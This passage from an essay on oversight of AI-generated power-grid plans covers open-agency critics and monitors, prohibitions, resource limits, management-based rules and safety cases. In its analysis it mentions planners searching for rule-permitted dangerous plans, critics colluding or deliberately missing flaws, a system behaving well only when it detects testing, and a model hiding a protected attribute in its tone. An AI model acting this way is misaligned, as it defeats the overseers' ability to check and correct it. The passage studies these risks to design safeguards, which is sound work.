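Engineers could use Lean to prove that the control software never sends two contradictory commands to the same substation, because that is a claim about the software. Lean alone can't prove that the software will never cause a national blackout, since that also depends on whether sensors freeze, how aging transformers behave and what tired operators do at night. A proof about these things has to start from a world model, and Lean can't check whether the model is true.

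*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a similar difference between closed and open worlds. In a closed world, such as a mathematics problem, the checker largely exists already. In an open institution, people state their purposes only partly, and no single checker covers everything they care about. The paper proposes turning those purposes into documents and other records that people can inspect and that limit what an AI agent may do. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, this is mostly work on the specification. It would help a government say what it wants from the grid, but the government would still need to predict what the plan would do.

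Mistakes in mathematics are also easier to reverse. OpenAI could publish hundreds of uncertain results at once because it could withdraw a bad one the next day. The main harm was the time mathematicians lost reading it. An operator that installed hundreds of unverified changes in a power grid could not correct the bad ones so easily.

### Separating the planner from its critics

If people can't recognise a dangerous plan, other AI systems might do it for them. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes what he calls an *open agency*. Instead of asking one AI system to choose a goal, make a plan and act on it, people would divide the work:

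- Several models propose different plans in response to a request, and people discard most of them.
- Other models criticise and compare the proposals, and people use these assessments to choose one.
- Separate agents carry out small parts of the chosen plan, each with its own budget and deadline.
- Independent monitors check progress, so that people can revise the plan.

For the power grid, the government might collect five plans and ask rival models to find the worst flaw in each. If a critic points out that the new software could disable both control centres, an engineer who would never have noticed the flaw may be able to confirm it. The critics then supply some of the expertise that the means condition requires.

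Drexler requires the proposals themselves to be interpretable, and they have to describe concrete actions that other agents can carry out. He doesn't expect people to follow how the models produce them. A poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Readable steps are not enough, however, because each of the three dangerous steps in the grid example was clear.

Several critics catch more flaws than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three critics misses 20% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a flaw only 0.8% of the time. If instead half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss a flaw about 10% of the time, and a fourth critic with the same blind spot would hardly help. Models trained on similar data or by the same company could easily share blind spots.

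Some critics doubt that dividing the work solves much. They argue that if planning a grid takes a superhuman system, that system could be dangerous in any role, and the models that check it may have to be just as capable. Drexler's model allows for this possibility, since it separates roles without limiting the ability of the systems that fill them. He answers that separate roles and small actions make imperfect safety methods more effective and failures less catastrophic. His defenders add that collusion between AI systems is hard to sustain if people keep the systems apart and reward them for exposing one another's faults.

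That argument is plausible for obvious faults, which a critic can demonstrate to a human engineer. It is weaker when the critics find nothing. To decide whether the plan is safe or the critics missed something, perhaps deliberately, the engineers need an estimate of how often the critics miss real flaws. Drexler proposes a design but offers no experimental test of it. He observes that people already use AI this way for everyday tasks, such as comparing travel plans, but a bad travel plan does far less damage than a bad engineering plan could.

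The approach can also be combined with mathematical proof. David Dalrymple (davidad) used Drexler's term "open agency" for his own proposal in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He has since replaced that draft with a plan for a programme at ARIA, a British research agency, and still considers the new plan a form of open agency.

### Forbidden actions and limits on resources

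A government that can't recognise a safe plan may still recognise some unsafe ones. It could reject any grid plan that lets the control software change its own monitors, removes the last manual switches or cuts off hospitals. Avoiding these faults is a *necessary condition* for a plan to be acceptable, but a plan that avoids them all could still be unsafe.

A government needs to know less to forbid an action than to prescribe a plan. Prescribing a way of running the grid requires knowing that a whole set of actions works together, while forbidding the removal of the manual switches requires knowing only that a grid without them would be too hard to restart. The government can then reject a 200-step plan because of one step, without understanding the other 199. In the three-step example, that rule alone would have left crews a way to restore power, although the software fault could still have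 caused a blackout.

But a plan can pass every rule and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to forbid. Suppose there are 20 ways for new software to wreck the grid, and the rules forbid 15 of them. If a planner's honest mistakes fall evenly across all 20, the rules stop 75% of its dangerous plans. If a planner instead searches for plans the rules allow, all its dangerous plans will use the other five ways, and the rules will stop none of them. A good record of catching honest mistakes may therefore overstate how well the rules would work against a planner that had learned to get past them.

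A planner can also follow a rule and still cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as an input to an AI system. The ban would be easy to enforce, but the system may still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, much as the model in the loan experiment hid nationality in its tone.

Limiting a plan's resources requires less guessing about how it might fail. The government could allow the new software to control at most 2% of the country's power grid, spend only a fixed budget and run for one month. Like the output floor on bank capital, these limits apply however the planner reasons. They reduce the damage from dangers that nobody foresaw, as long as the system can't gain more resources by persuading people or taking over other computers. But a plan limited to 2% of the grid can't deliver most of the benefits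 of reorganising the whole grid.

Some prohibitions could be built into machines. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time. They consider these useful early applications because the specifications are narrow and don't require a model of the whole world. Such a synthesiser could still make a pathogen missing from its list, but nobody could use it to make the listed ones.

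Under a stricter kind of rule, any plan that passes is safe. For instance, the government might let an AI system display advice but never control equipment. The system could not then damage the grid directly, but its advice could still persuade an engineer to damage it. The government could prevent that only by ignoring the advice. In general, rules strict enough to guarantee safety tend to rule out much of what makes the planner useful.

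### Rules for the planner's developer

If the government can't check either the results or the method well enough, it can look at how the developer built and tested the planner. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI in general. They argue that AI systems are too varied, and change too quickly, for a regulator to prescribe safe designs or define every output that matters. A regulator can still use an ordinary performance test for a narrow product, such as a braking test for a car with AI-assisted brakes.

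"Leashes, Not Guardrails" compares fixed rules to guardrails and management-based rules to a leash, which gives a dog some freedom but needs a person to hold it. Under management-based rules, a developer would have to record what its system is for, look for ways it could fail, have testers try to make it misbehave, and keep monitoring it after release. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. A system with a bad history might need closer monitoring, or prior approval of the developer's management plan. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems.

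These rules could achieve more than asking the AI system to analyse its own plan. The developer knows what it rewarded in training, which tests the system failed and what went wrong inside the company, and the rules would make it use that knowledge. But a developer can know all this without knowing why the system's plan would move a control centre onto another network. Management-based rules work best when the firm understands its hazards, and here the developer may understand only some of them.

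Coglianese and Crum distinguish three possible faults, and management-based rules work better against some than others. A developer may have harmful goals, which outside auditors might notice in its records. It may have good goals but train the system badly, which required testing could reveal. Or the system may defy both the developer and the regulator. Tests are least reliable in this last case, because the system might behave well whenever it recognises that it is being tested.

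Coglianese and Crum cite falls in toxic pollution and foodborne illness as evidence that planning rules can work. That evidence applies much less to a system whose first serious failure might be permanent.

### Safety cases for AI systems

A developer could also have to present a safety case for the planner, as offshore operators do for their platforms. Dalrymple and colleagues want such cases to include numerical guarantees, because passing tests doesn't rule out faults that the testers missed. They note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had tested it for months.

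One proposal compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers can now calculate how a new bridge will carry a load before anyone crosses it. But developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a language model will act in a new situation, so its safety case has to rely more on tests.

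An overseer reviewing a safety case for the grid planner would need the same three capacities as one reviewing a food-safety plan.

| Capacity | What the reviewer would need | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent planning** | Training records, failed tests and reports of bad behaviour inside the company | The developer discloses only favourable results |
| **Technical capacity** | The ability to judge whether the tests would expose a planner that hides faults | Nobody knows of a test that would |
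| **Checking execution** | Evidence that the system in use is the one that the developer tested, and that monitoring continues | The developer updates the system after the review |

Laws can do a lot about the first and third by requiring developers to keep records, show them to auditors and undergo a new review after major changes, and by protecting employees who report problems. Coglianese and Crum stress that nobody can audit a system without information about how it was trained or how it operates. They also warn that, without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions".

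More money and access can improve technical capacity, but only up to the limits of what anyone knows. When a plan comes from a superhuman planner, even the best reviewers may know which tests the developer ran but not whether those tests would reveal a deliberately hidden danger.

Moving some trust from the planner to a developer is still useful. Courts can question the developer's staff and fine the company, and auditors can compare its tests with those of its rivals. Both can check whether the company skipped a test, hid a failure or released a different model than the one it described. Safety systems commonly fail in these ways, and human reviewers can detect such failures without being smarter than the AI.

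However, the developer and auditors can't vouch for the control software on that basis alone. If they judge the planner by tests it may recognise and explanations it wrote, their approval still depends partly on trusting the planner. The software could still shut down the grid even if an auditor honestly certifies that the developer followed every required procedure.
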